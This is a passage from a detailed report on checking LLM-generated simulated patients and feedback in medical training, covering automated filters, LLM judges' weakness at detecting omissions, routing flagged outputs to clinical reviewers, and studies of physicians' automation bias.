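The threshold also suits patients better than students. In the main example, a woman who is six months pregnant asks if she can take aspirin. GPT-4o-mini's unfiltered answer advises her to consult her provider, adds that low doses may be recommended for women at risk of preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), and warns against regular or high doses. The system classifies this as a high-risk answer that prescribes medication. The version it releases omits preeclampsia and refers her to her obstetrician. Yet Nasarian and colleagues note that guidelines recommend aspirin for some women at high risk of preeclampsia. This caution may be reasonable for an anonymous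 patient, but it would remove information that a student needs to learn.

*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful split, rating grounding and clinical status separately. In this benchmark, an LLM explains discharge instructions to a simulated patient, and a judge model, Gemma-4-31B, checks each of the LLM's claims on both scales. Grounding is whether the discharge note supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Clinical status is whether the claim is appropriate, questionable or harmful, regardless of the note.

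Keeping the scales apart matters even more for a simulated patient. For example, a case might involve a woman who takes her weekly methotrexate every day because she misread the label. "I take it every morning" describes a harmful practice, but the case supports the statement and the student is supposed to discover the error. A filter that checked only for harm would flag the statement, while one that also checked grounding could allow it. Clinical status matters more for claims that the case leaves open, since an invented insulin dose needs review but the name of her cat doesn't. In feedback, a harmful claim needs a flag whatever its source, because the student reads feedback as instruction.

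Physicians checked how well the judge did this on only 80 claims, which the researchers selected partly by the judge's own labels. Jang and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On grounding, kappa was 0.574 between the judge and the physicians, not far below the 0.669 between physicians. On clinical status, it was 0.412 compared with 0.589, mainly because the judge labelled too many claims as harmful. That is better than labelling too few, but it gives the reviewers more to read.

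The same benchmark has a check on the simulated patient that could run during a live session. After every turn, another small model marks the reply as pass, warn or fail for problems such as hallucination, repetition or breaking character. For minor and moderate problems, the reply stands, and the simulated patient gets a correction before its next one. For severe problems, the system discards the reply and generates another, and it ends the session if the problem persists after two retries. Students would already have read the replies with minor or moderate problems, so a school that copied this design would have to classify any error about doses, allergies or test results as severe. Two emergency physicians found the simulated patients convincing on the whole, but they did not rate the accuracy of the check.

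### What LLM judges overlook

All of these checks examine text that the LLM has produced, but some of the most serious faults are omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how well LLM judges find them. They studied clinical notes of the kind written by AI scribes, which draft a record from a recorded consultation, rather than training tools. The task is close to checking feedback for a student, since the judge reads a transcript and a text about it and should flag what the text lacks. In three published human audits, omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of the errors in AI scribes' notes.

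To score a judge on omissions, Fox and colleagues needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. They couldn't use doctors' reference notes from public datasets, because all 98 they audited differed materially from the matching transcripts. So they had models extract the facts from each transcript, audit the list and repair the note to match it. Then they made a copy of each repaired note with a single error, by removing, adding or altering one fact, and a panel of models verified each removal. They tested the judges on 495 such pairs, 293 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content. They also graded each missing fact as critical, supporting or peripheral, and recorded whether the note still mentioned it elsewhere.

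Models did most of this work, but clinicians checked parts of it. A physician co-author reviewed samples from several stages. A clinician outside the study used the same severity rubric to grade 12 findings from a companion project, matching nine grades exactly and differing by one grade on the other three. The rubric greatly improved agreement between models. Two models that graded severity without it agreed barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.177), while a pair that used it reached 0.662.

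The eight judges differed in three ways: whether they checked the note only for accuracy or also for completeness, whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the researchers asked them once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below the matching sound note, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The judges' results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

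Even this result overstates how well the judges would perform in a working filter, which never has a sound version of the same note for comparison. On single notes, the best judge that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the sound ones. Two of the yes-or-no judges flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the sound ones.

The researchers then tried five kinds of remedy. The first three are the choices that separate the eight judges.

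| Remedy | Change in the paired score on omissions | What happened to the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about completeness as well as accuracy | +0.036 to +0.082 | Flags on flawed and sound notes rose together |
| Ask for a score instead of yes or no | +0.043 to +0.073 | Flags on both fell together |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | +0.036 on average | Little change in either |
| Tell the judge explicitly to report omissions | +0.051 | Sensitivity rose from 13.1% to 25.6%, with false alarms unchanged at 12.1% |
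| Let a program rewrite the prompt and keep the versions that score best | +0.004 on new notes | Sensitivity fell from 13.0% to 8.4%, with false alarms unchanged at 6.4% |

The explicit instruction helped most in practice, and a school should include one. The researchers run the judge from that test in their own production evaluations, and its prompt originally stated that omissions are not errors. Anyone who buys a filter should ask to read its prompt. Still, a judge that misses three-quarters of the omissions and flags one in eight sound notes is not much use.

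In the fifth result, a rewritten prompt for another checker gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations that the researchers used to choose it, but did 2.3 points worse than the original on 47 new ones. A school that tunes its filter on only a few cases can easily mistake a gain like this for a real improvement.

Fox and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that an omission leaves no text for the judge to cite. When a note gives the wrong dose, the judge can find the dose and compare it with the transcript. Fu and colleagues had earlier found a similar weakness in language models outside medicine. Human reviewers may not share it, since physicians in a separate study of AI-drafted patient messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

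Newer judges might do somewhat better. These judges had no room for step-by-step reasoning, and giving one of them more room raised its paired score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. A judge from Google's Gemini family flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate of 0.9% to 3.6%. But in both tests the judges were still worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content, and more reasoning widened that gap because it helped even more with added and altered content.

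Replacing the open question with a fact-by-fact check helped most. Fox and colleagues built a system that lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, grades how serious it would be to lose each one, and then flags the note if any critical fact is missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and each flag names the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin. A cheaper version, at about 4.6 cents per note, puts the same steps into one prompt and gives the model ample room to reason. It caught 36.9% at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, but it gives only a number and doesn't name the missing fact.

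The system's accuracy depends heavily on how it combines its findings. On a smaller set of notes, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the omissions, while an average over the same findings caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. Accuracy also depends on the quality of the list of facts. A crude version that checked about 62 unedited facts per consultation wrongly flagged 98.7% of the sound notes.

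A medical school has an advantage here because the approved case already lists the facts, and the clinician can mark the critical ones while approving it. If the student asks about allergies and the case includes penicillin, the filter can check whether penicillin is in the reply. All four faults in the perioperative study were of this kind. For feedback, the instructor's checklist can serve as the list, and the filter can check whether the comment mentions each critical question the student failed to ask. For a newly generated case, the school needs a template of what every case must contain, such as medicines, allergies and relevant test results.

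### Which faults a filter can be trusted to flag

None of these studies measured filter sensitivity on a simulated patient's replies, so it has to be inferred from similar settings. Filters seem most dependable for errors that contradict an approved source, such as giving a daily dose when the case specifies a weekly one, or denying an allergy that the case records. A claim check is the right tool for these errors. It should also catch most leaks of the diagnosis if the case lists what the patient must withhold, and a blocklist of the exact terms can serve as a simple backup.

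Without an approved source, the same errors are much harder to catch. Fox and colleagues tested the best of their eight judges on 300 clinical texts that physicians had labeled, without giving it transcripts for comparison. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it flagged 51.3% of the texts that contained an error. Newly generated cases have no approved source, so a clinician should read all of them, whether or not the filter flags them.

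Judgements of harm are less reliable. If a model flags a claim as dangerous, a clinician has good reason to check it, but she should expect many false alarms and shouldn't let the filter block the output on its own. The platform's self-harm filter has this problem most severely, and for psychiatric cases a school should treat it as a source of faults.

None of these filters can establish that a text is complete. Even the best method missed about 41% of critical omissions and 63% of omissions overall. When the note still mentioned the missing fact in another section, that method caught only 4 of 57 omissions. In a simulated case, an example would be a penicillin allergy that is missing from the allergy list but still appears in a passing remark about a childhood rash. Feedback that affects a student's progress should go to a clinician even when the filter doesn't flag it.

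A school should test any filter it chooses on its own material, because published rates don't carry over reliably. Fox and colleagues' cheaper method flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10, which gave the 6.2% false-alarm rate in their benchmark. On real notes from commercial scribes, the same rule would have flagged about 44% of those in which a panel had verified no problem. A school can take a few dozen outputs that its clinicians have approved, plant known faults in copies of them (deletions as well as wrong facts), and count how many the filter flags in each group. It also needs those counts to choose a threshold.

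## Routing a flagged output to an expert

A flag only marks an output as suspect. The school still has to stop the output, find someone qualified to judge it, tell the students the judgement, and use it to update the filter.

### The procedure after a flag

Suppose the filter has flagged a new case in which the woman with rheumatoid arthritis takes 15 mg of methotrexate every morning.

1. Hold the output. The tool stores the text exactly as the LLM wrote it and keeps it from every student. It should hold the whole case and not only the flagged line, because the LLM may have written symptoms or blood results to fit the wrong dose.
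2. Decide what the learner sees meanwhile. Students can work on another approved case. If the flagged item is feedback, the tool can show the checklist results immediately and tell the student that comments will follow. A live reply needs a substitute within seconds.
3. Attach the reason for the flag and the context. The reviewer needs the flagged sentence, the line of the case or drug reference that it contradicts, the student's question if there was one, and the model's name and version. A bare score of 6 out of 10 would force her to search the text for the problem. She should still read all of it, because the filter may have found one fault and missed another.
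4. Choose the reviewer. A pharmacist can settle a methotrexate dose in a minute, while a psychiatrist might have to look it up. The tool should also have a deputy and a deadline for each kind of flag, or items will sit with someone who is on leave.
5. Record the decision. The reviewer's disposition is to keep, edit or discard the item. The record should include her name, the date, the old and new wording, and whether the item was actually faulty. That last point needs its own field, because reviewers also edit sound sentences to improve them.
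6. Release or replace the output. An edited case should go back through the filter and a trial conversation, since the correction may clash with something elsewhere in the script. If students have already seen the fault, the school should tell them what was wrong.
7. Feed the result back to the filter. Each decision gives the school a labelled example. After a few months, the examples reveal the filter's precision, which is the share of flagged outputs that are in fact faulty, and which rule causes the most false alarms. They are no help in finding the faults that the filter missed, because nobody reviewed the outputs it passed.

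When the flagged output is a live reply, the last five steps usually happen after the session has ended, so the student's experience depends almost entirely on the second step.

### What to do with a held live reply

The tool can ask the LLM for another reply, and the student notices only a delay. This works well if the fault was a random slip, but badly if the LLM keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a confusingly worded case leads the LLM to give the wrong dose in 80% of its replies to one question, and the filter flags 75% of the wrong replies and none of the right ones. On the first attempt, 20% of students get the wrong dose, 20% get the right one, and the filter holds the replies to the other 60%. If the tool keeps regenerating until a reply passes, wrong and right doses get through equally often, so half the students end up with the wrong one. If it showed a placeholder after the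 first attempt instead, only 20% would. One retry is therefore a sensible limit.

Regeneration also fails when the filter is wrong. The platform filter blocked every denial that repeated the words of a question about self-harm, so it would probably block a regenerated denial that repeated them too.

A neutral placeholder, such as "reply withheld", appears immediately and cannot introduce a new error. But it makes the simulation less realistic and leaves the student's reasonable question unanswered. If an AI then scores the interview, it may mark the student down for not obtaining information that the tool withheld, so the scoring instructions have to exempt withheld replies.

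A pre-approved line keeps the patient in character. "I'd rather not talk about that today" does little harm when the student asks about her garden, but "I'm not sure" becomes a clinical finding when the student asks about allergies. The student may record that the patient doesn't know her allergies when the case lists a penicillin allergy. In a patient with suspected dementia, the same line looks like a symptom. A school can avoid this by approving a separate line for each fact that matters, so that the tool answers a question about allergies with the sentence about penicillin. This only works if the software recognises what the student asked.

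Pausing the session gives a clinician time to look at the flagged reply. This suits a scheduled class with a teacher in the room, but not a student practising alone at night, who may have to wait until morning. A pause also interrupts conversations in which timing is part of the skill, such as breaking bad news. In a graded exam, it gives some students a different test from the others.

Calling an instructor is most useful when the concern is the student rather than the text, for example when a conversation about abuse has upset her. The instructor can stop the exercise and talk to her. This doesn't work if no instructor is on duty, and instructors will learn to ignore the calls if false alarms are frequent. An instructor who is good at supporting students may not be the right person to check an insulin dose.

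A reasonable sequence for most practice sessions would be one retry, then an approved line for the topic, then a placeholder if no line fits. No published trial has compared these options, so a school should test them with its own students.

### A worked example: StsPatient

StsPatient, a simulator of patients with cognitive impairment, uses a placeholder. *Beyond Prompt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the simulator was built to train staff such as nurses and therapists. The patient can have trouble with memory, attention, processing speed, reasoning or social understanding. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote about 1,000 pairs of examples, one impaired and one healthy. The researchers then measured the average difference between the impaired and healthy examples in the internal state of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The program adds this difference to Qwen3-8B's internal state as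 the model writes. The severity setting, from 0 to 1, is the probability that it does so at each word or part of a word.

This method gives fine control over severity, but it can also produce abusive replies. In one of the researchers' examples, a therapist worries that the patient is turning into a hermit. At severity 0, the patient admits to pulling away from people. At 0.8 and above, the patient swears at or insults the therapist.

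Zhang and colleagues therefore added a blocklist to the experiments with human participants. If a reply contains a listed term, the program masks the content with a neutral placeholder and flags it for review. The learner sees the placeholder immediately, before any review, so a reviewer who approves the reply can't restore it to the conversation.

The researchers found no flagged outputs in their logs at severities below 0.8. They also ran an additional LLM filter on all the samples above 0.5 from their severity experiment, and it caught every harmful one. They don't report how many samples there were or how many harmless replies the filter stopped, and a filter that stopped everything would also have caught every harmful sample. They warn that the severity finding may not hold for other prompts, problems or models, and that keyword filtering is only a partial safeguard.

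The 0.8 figure also depends on what was on the list. In the hermit example, the patient at severity 0.6 feels that everyone else is "better off without me", which a clinician would treat as a possible sign of suicidal thinking. The phrase contains no offensive word, so a keyword filter would probably pass it. Hearing it could be valuable for a student who is ready to follow it up, but an expert should decide that beforehand.

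The main experiment probably didn't test the placeholder much. Five graduate students played therapists in 50 conversations with StsPatient, at severity settings between 0.25 and 0.4. Those settings are well below the level that produced flags, so the students may never have seen a masked reply, and how trainees react to one is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues call for human oversight, but they don't specify who reviews the flags, how quickly, or what happens to the decision. A school that used StsPatient would have to settle those details itself. Suppose the patient insults a nursing student at severity 0.9 and the program masks the reply. The flag should go to a simulation educator and a clinician who works with dementia, who can judge whether the insult is a believable symptom or gratuitous. They may well keep it, because dealing with insults is part of caring for such patients. The student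 has missed the chance to respond, but her teacher can show her the masked reply in the debriefing and ask what she would have said.

The reviewers could then take that word off the list for this case, or the school could limit the severity. Zhang and colleagues define severe impairment as 0.7 to 0.9, so a limit just below 0.8 removes roughly half of that range. This may be a small loss for teaching, because at a severity of 0.4, the patient with poor social understanding scored 4.51 out of 5 for training value in conversations with human therapists. However, the raters were the same five graduate students, and they judged conversations they hadn't taken part in.

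### Approving the rules in advance

A school can also put most of the human work before the session. Ul Haq (2026), in *A pedagogically guided LLM framework for scaffolding human–AI cocreation*, proposes this for school projects in which groups of students develop ideas with an LLM's help. The teacher approves a specification for each activity, including what the students must produce themselves and what help the LLM may give. During the lesson, before students see each draft, software checks its form and an LLM judge looks for content or decisions that belong to the students.

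If a draft fails, or the judge is uncertain, the system withholds it and may try again a limited number of times. If nothing passes, a student who asked for help gets an approved fallback message or a referral to the teacher. If the help was unprompted, the system sends nothing. Before delivering a reply, the system checks that the students are still working on the same activity and discards the reply if they have moved on. Simulated patients need this check too, because a regenerated answer about allergies is confusing if the student has already asked about alcohol.

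StsPatient sends a flagged reply to a reviewer later, whereas Ul Haq's system doesn't routinely send individual drafts to anyone. It relies on the teacher's judgement as written into the rules, which makes it fast and cheap to run. But no expert sees the withheld drafts unless the school adds that step, so nobody would learn that a rule was blocking good answers. Ul Haq says the system should not be used in any setting until independent raters have labelled test replies, to measure how often the judge lets violations through and how often it rejects acceptable help. Ul Haq proposes the design but provides no working system.

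The system screens student messages before they reach the LLM and alerts the teacher when a student discloses a risk, such as thoughts of self-harm. If it can identify the student, it also sends them a fixed private acknowledgement. If the message is in a shared workspace, it still alerts the teacher, but without replying to the group or attributing the message to a particular student.

A medical school would have to adapt this part, since its students ask simulated patients about suicide as an exercise and an alert on every mention would be useless. The school could limit alerts to messages in which students seem to be talking about themselves, such as "I felt like that last year", and add a button for leaving the role and contacting a person. Software will sometimes misjudge such messages, and a false alarm does much less harm than a miss.

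### Reason codes

A reason code is a short label for why an item needs review, and it lets the tool choose a reviewer without a person reading every flag first. *MedFailBench* (Ozkan, 2026) offers a starting set. Ozkan, an internal medicine doctor, wrote or adapted 44 synthetic cases of unsafe AI answers and labelled most of them with one of six "safety gates", each giving the main reason a clinician should look at the answer.

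MedFailBench does not match its labels to reviewers, so the assignments in the table below are suggestions. The last two rows add self-harm and patient behavior, which none of the six labels covers. Most of the labels concern advice, so they fit feedback better than the simulated patient's lines.

| Reason code | Example in a training tool | Who reviews it first |
|---|---|---|
| Missed urgent escalation | Feedback praises a student who booked a routine appointment for a man with crushing chest pain | Emergency physician |
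| Unsafe remote dosing | Feedback recommends restarting methotrexate without asking about kidney function | Pharmacist |
| Unsafe discharge reassurance | Feedback approves of sending home a woman with a sudden, severe headache | Physician in the case's specialty |
| Evidence fabrication or overclaim | Feedback cites a trial that doesn't exist | Medical librarian, then a specialist if the trial is real |
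| Unsafe protocol execution detail | Feedback turns general advice on insulin into instructions for setting up an infusion | Pharmacist or senior nurse |
| Source support gap | The patient mentions a medicine that isn't in the case | Simulation educator, who asks a pharmacist if the medicine affects the diagnosis or treatment |
| Self-harm or abuse | The patient describes a method of self-harm | Psychiatrist |
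| Portrayal | The patient reveals the diagnosis or behaves like a stereotype | Simulation educator |

Ozkan also grades severity from 1, for awkward wording with little clinical risk, to 5, for unsafe action or false reassurance. A school could use the grade to decide which items experts review first. In a training tool, the grade should reflect what would happen if the student later acted on the output with a real patient.

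Four of Ozkan's 44 cases still have no safety gate, and a school will also see items that fit none of its codes, so it needs an "other" code with a named person responsible for it. It should also let an item carry two codes, because a reply with a wrong dose and an insult needs two kinds of reviewer. Only one clinician reviewed the MedFailBench cases, and Ozkan hasn't yet measured whether a second would choose the same labels. A school can check agreement on its own codes with little effort by having two people code the same 50 flags.

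Some checks can be done without a doctor. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark for AI assistants that help doctors. Eight trained annotators checked and corrected the labels, scoring criteria and expected software actions for all 1,296 turns, and a physician joined them in judging whether each of the 324 conversations was realistic. A school could train a simulation educator to compare flagged replies with the approved case and send only the clinical questions to clinicians. Du and colleagues didn't test whether dividing the work this way catches as many errors as having physicians check everything.

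### Flags raised by learners

On PCS.ai, a commercial simulation platform, learners who disagree with an AI assessment can also ask for a person to review a particular checklist item and decide. In *AI Needs SP Educators. Here's Where*, a post on the company's blog, Castleberry (2026) argues that this work suits SP educators, who train actors to play patients, because they already settle disputes when students contest their scores. The argument is plausible, but it comes from the vendor, and she gives no figures on how many reviews learners request or how often those reviews change the assessment.

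Students' requests for expert review are a biased sample of the errors, because students complain about credit they were denied but rarely report credit they didn't earn. The AI that Brace and colleagues tested scored students more generously than the expert did on whether they accepted the patient's wishes, and students would report few errors of that kind through a review button.

A similar button could cover live replies, so that a student can mark something that sounds wrong and carry on. The flag would follow the same route as one from a filter, but the student has already seen the text. The tool should therefore keep the reply from reaching other students if the fault lies in the case, and the student who raised the flag should hear the outcome. Students will also flag things that are merely surprising, such as a patient who contradicts herself because the case requires it. Explaining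 the contradiction is useful teaching, but it should wait until after the session so that it doesn't spoil the exercise.

### Who answers for the decision

Each decision on a flagged output should carry the name of the person who made it. But much of what students see after a flag comes from earlier choices, such as the wording of a pre-approved line or the rule that a masked reply stays masked. Someone should sign for those as well. The course director is the obvious person to do so, and can also decide when the tool isn't fit to use. A vendor can be responsible for the software working as documented, but it can't decide what a school's students should learn.

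Professional guidance leaves much of this to schools. The list of principles for medical education in the AAMC's *Meeting the Moment* includes a human-centred focus, ethical and transparent use, and monitoring and evaluation. Its separate list for admissions and residency selection includes the heading "Incorporate Human Judgment". None of these headings specifies who signs off on a corrected dose. The AAMC's *Applying the Principles for Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Medical Education* (2025) is a workshop sheet about a fictional school that plans to use AI patients. It leaves participants to work out how the school's considerations would change if it used them for graded assessment rather than practice. A right of appeal may be enough for practice scores.

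Simulation standards are more specific about the patient. Castleberry cites the Standards of Best Practice from ASPE, the association for people who run programmes with actors. She links Domain 2 to the contents of a case, such as the history, signs and demeanour, and Domain 3 to how the actor portrays the role, including what the patient volunteers and withholds. By extension, a simulation educator could be responsible for the portrayal, but the school would still need a clinician to be responsible for the medical content.

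In the European Union, the AI Act will also cover tools that grade learners. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which in education include systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, even when the results only guide what the learner does next. An AI that scores students' interviews very probably counts as high-risk, and one that gives practice scores may too. A simulated patient that talks to students without assessing them probably doesn't. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), notes that the Act does not treat every AI system in education as high-risk.

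The duty doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists education among the fields the new date covers.

Under the Act, the school must assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. A right of appeal like the one on PCS.ai would help, but only if the student notices the error. Schools that plan to release AI scores immediately and audit a sample later, as Takahashi and colleagues propose, should ask a lawyer whether that is enough oversight.

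## Reviewing a flagged output: what experts catch and miss

Sending a flagged item to the right clinician helps only if she notices the fault. Physicians who review AI drafts often miss errors, so a school should decide how the review will work before relying on it.

### How to review an item

Suppose a student has interviewed the woman who takes methotrexate, and an LLM has written feedback that praises his questions about joint stiffness, mentions in passing that she takes 15 mg every day, and omits that he forgot to ask about alcohol. The filter flags the dose. A hurried reviewer changes "every day" to "once a week" and releases the feedback, so the student isn't told that he should have asked about alcohol.

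A better review starts from a written standard that defines a fault for this kind of item and gives examples of what does and doesn't count. For feedback, the standard might count a wrong dose or failure to mention a critical question as a fault, but not clumsy phrasing. For a simulated patient's replies, it also has to cover how the patient talks. In *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model*, the experts objected to replies that broke off or didn't answer the question, and to patients who described their pain in anatomical terms. They suggested everyday Malay expressions instead, such as "ubat kencing manis" for diabetes medicine. Reviewers need to know how local patients speak to make such corrections.

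The reviewer then opens the case beside the output, along with the transcript if she is checking feedback. If she works from memory, she will probably compare the dose with what she would prescribe, and so miss a dose that is medically reasonable but contradicts the script. Reading the documents side by side is hard on a phone, but in a study of eye surgeons described below, three of the nine did one session on a smartphone although the researchers had told them to use a computer.

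The reviewer first checks each statement in the output against the case. Then she goes through the case, or the instructor's checklist, and looks for each critical fact in the output. She finds the missing question about alcohol on this second pass, because nothing in the feedback would lead her to it. The filter does worst at this part, since LLM judges miss most omissions.

Finally, the reviewer records her decision and a reason, which can be as short as "dose corrected to match the case, missed alcohol question added". If she is unsure, or if the course team disputes her decision, a second clinician reviews the item without seeing the first decision. If their decisions differ, the course director decides and adds the ruling to the standard as an example, so that the same dispute doesn't keep coming up.

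This procedure is untested as a whole. The reasons for its parts come from studies of exam questions, patient messages and simulated consultations.

### Why a discarded item isn't always a faulty one

*Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology* (Ould Ismail, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a review done as part of ordinary teaching at Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center, where GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions for weekly sessions with pathology residents. Before each session, a reviewer, usually the faculty member leading it, scored each question from 1 to 5 for clarity and accuracy, then kept, edited or discarded it. The 19 reviewers were 13 attending physicians, 3 fellows and 3 senior residents, all working in their own subspecialty. Of 260 questions, they kept 108 as written (41.5%), edited 86 (33.1%) and discarded 66 (25.4%).

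Most of the discarded questions were not wrong, so the 25% is not a fault rate. The table gives the published percentages as counts, with a judgement on whether each complaint would also make a training case faulty.

| Reason for discarding | Questions (of 66) | A fault in a training case? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong educational focus | 19 | Usually not, though the case may be useless for that course |
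| Too easy | 17 | No |
| Too difficult or obscure | 11 | No, unless it misleads students about what is common |
| No correct answer among the options | 7 | Yes |
| Misinterpretation or weak alignment | 5 | Often |
| Poor construction | 2 | Sometimes |
| Repeats another question | 2 | No |
| Other | 3 | Unknown |

Reviewers discarded 14 questions, about 5% of the total, for technical inaccuracy. The true rate of factual errors must have been higher, because reviewers also repaired wrong questions. One comment described an answer as "totally incorrect as initially written". The review outcomes alone don't show how much higher the rate was.

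Questions that reviewers discarded averaged 4.2 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 4.6 for those they kept unchanged. In a statistical model, clarity predicted reviewers' decisions, while the effect of accuracy was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. A school that released every question scoring 4 or more would probably release many that its own reviewers would have discarded.

The split also varied a lot by subspecialty. Reviewers kept 54 of 90 molecular pathology questions unchanged (60%), compared with 54 of the other 170 (32%). They discarded 25 of 60 microbiology questions (42%), compared with 41 of the other 200 (about 21%). Informatics questions had the lowest average scores for both clarity and accuracy, at 3.6, though there were few of them.

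Ould Ismail and colleagues suggest that molecular pathology is easier for an LLM because published rules govern how to classify a genetic variant, whereas microbiology depends on local patterns of infection, changing drug resistance and complicated laboratory routines. The reviewers' comments give this some support. Reviewers complained of unrealistic laboratory workflows, and one discarded a question because newer guidelines had moved away from it, both problems that a general physician might have missed.

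However, the same figures could mean that the microbiologists were stricter. Most questions had only one reviewer, and the researchers caution that the differences may partly reflect reviewers' own standards, especially where only a few people covered a subspecialty. The researchers also generated questions to fill gaps in the residents' knowledge, so the topics weren't a fair sample of each field. A school should still match reviewers to the subject, as Dartmouth did, but it should also have two specialists independently review some of the same items. If one microbiologist discards 12 of 20 cases and another discards 4 of the same 20, the difference comes from the reviewers, and the school should not yet attribute the discards to the model.

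### How many planted errors physicians catch

In the pathology study, nobody knew in advance which questions were wrong, so there was no way to count the faults that reviewers missed. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) made this count possible by using drafts with known errors. According to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, Biro and colleagues recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in a hospital system in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit a reply before "sending" it. Four of the 18 drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission.

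On average, the 20 physicians each missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four. For each error, 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix it, so the catch rate was 25% to 35%. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited.

At most nine of the 20 physicians sent a given draft unedited, and at least 13 left its error in place, so at least four changed the wording and still missed the error. Edits in a review log are therefore weak evidence that someone checked an item properly, because the reviewer may only have polished the sentences.

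The physicians also liked the drafts. Of the 20, 18 agreed that they were trustworthy and 15 that they were safe to use.

This small simulation included four errors and concerned messages to patients, so its percentages may not carry over to training material. A reviewer of a flagged item has some advantages, because she knows the filter flagged it and, for a live reply or feedback, has an approved case to check it against. But she may also be more relaxed, because no patient is waiting. As Fox and colleagues noted, Biro's physicians, unlike LLM judges, caught omissions about as well as factual errors, but the physicians missed most of both.

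*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots, clinicians used few of the AI drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. These results differ from the simulation's, but the simulation is arguably the closer comparison for a reviewer who has to decide on every item in a queue, because a busy clinician can ignore a poor draft and write her own reply.

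### What slips into the drafts that clinicians choose

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, studied a sample of 1,570 messages from Stanford Health Care, where clinicians had used 132 of the AI drafts and discarded the rest. An LLM judge marked the errors in every draft, using a list of 59 error types and examples of how clinicians had answered similar messages. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors and the discarded ones 0.69.

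Clinicians were fairly good at rejecting bad drafts, especially those with obvious problems. The drafts they used were less likely to answer only part of the patient's question, contain another patient's data, or greet the patient by the wrong name. But a few subtler errors were slightly more common in the drafts they used, including failing to refer the patient for more urgent care, omitting advice on when to seek help, not considering other possible diagnoses, and departing from clinical guidelines.

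This fits the idea that reviewers react to what is on the page, but the evidence for it is thin. The largest of these increases, 1.1 percentage points, could reflect one or two messages, since the 132 used drafts contained only 36 errors. The LLM judge is also poorly suited to measuring this. On 100 messages that a physician also labelled, its error types exactly matched hers on 50, and it found errors in 36 messages while she found them in 57. Chen and colleagues also counted errors in the drafts, not in the replies clinicians sent, so a clinician may have added the missing advice before sending.

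The finding is still a reason not to take a low discard rate as evidence that the material is good, because the drafts that pass a quick review are the ones whose faults are hardest to see.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. It arises because clicking to accept a fluent draft is easier than checking it, and because reviewers who have seen many sound drafts expect the next one to be sound too.

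In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), doctors described this in their own work. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital produced 432 answers to 144 common questions about cataract surgery, with each question answered in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a GPT-4o draft directly, and telling the LLM what to change. Other doctors in the group then rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm, without knowing which method had been used.

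The doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly (23.6%) and 51 of the 144 they could revise by instructing the AI (35.4%). Many of the drafts were fine, so these figures don't measure how many errors the doctors missed. But in group discussions, several admitted to leaving advice they disagreed with. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week. The surgeon who reviewed it would have said two, but he left it because it was "not completely wrong". Another doctor said the AI's answers "can manipulate our thinking".

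The hair-washing example shows why the written standard needs to be specific. Under the rule "correct anything inaccurate", the surgeon has to decide whether one week is inaccurate, but the rule "advice on recovery must match the hospital's leaflet" removes that decision. In teaching, small concessions like this would also make every case drift toward the model's defaults, and no single review would reveal it.

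Across the two editing conditions, the doctors made 63 deletions of redundant detail, 43 additions, 27 corrections and 9 changes of wording. Some corrections fixed important errors. One draft falsely told patients that no needle goes into the eye during surgery, and another told them to fast for six hours when two are enough under local anaesthetic.

Doctors in the study also did better with an AI draft than without one. Raters marked 14 of the answers doctors wrote themselves as harmful, compared with 7 of the directly edited drafts and 5 of those revised by instruction. The doctors' own answers were much shorter, at about 90 characters against 335 or more, and doctors who wrote from scratch worried about forgetting something. But Sharma and colleagues did not include a group of unreviewed drafts, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the doctors.

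Asking an LLM to revise a case can introduce new errors. The LLM carried out instructions wrongly in five instances. For example, it removed the second sentence when a doctor told it to remove the third. The tool highlighted every change, which helped doctors notice mistakes. Reviewers should reread the whole revision, since the LLM could wrongly delete an important detail, such as a mention of penicillin.

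### Whether editing improves the result

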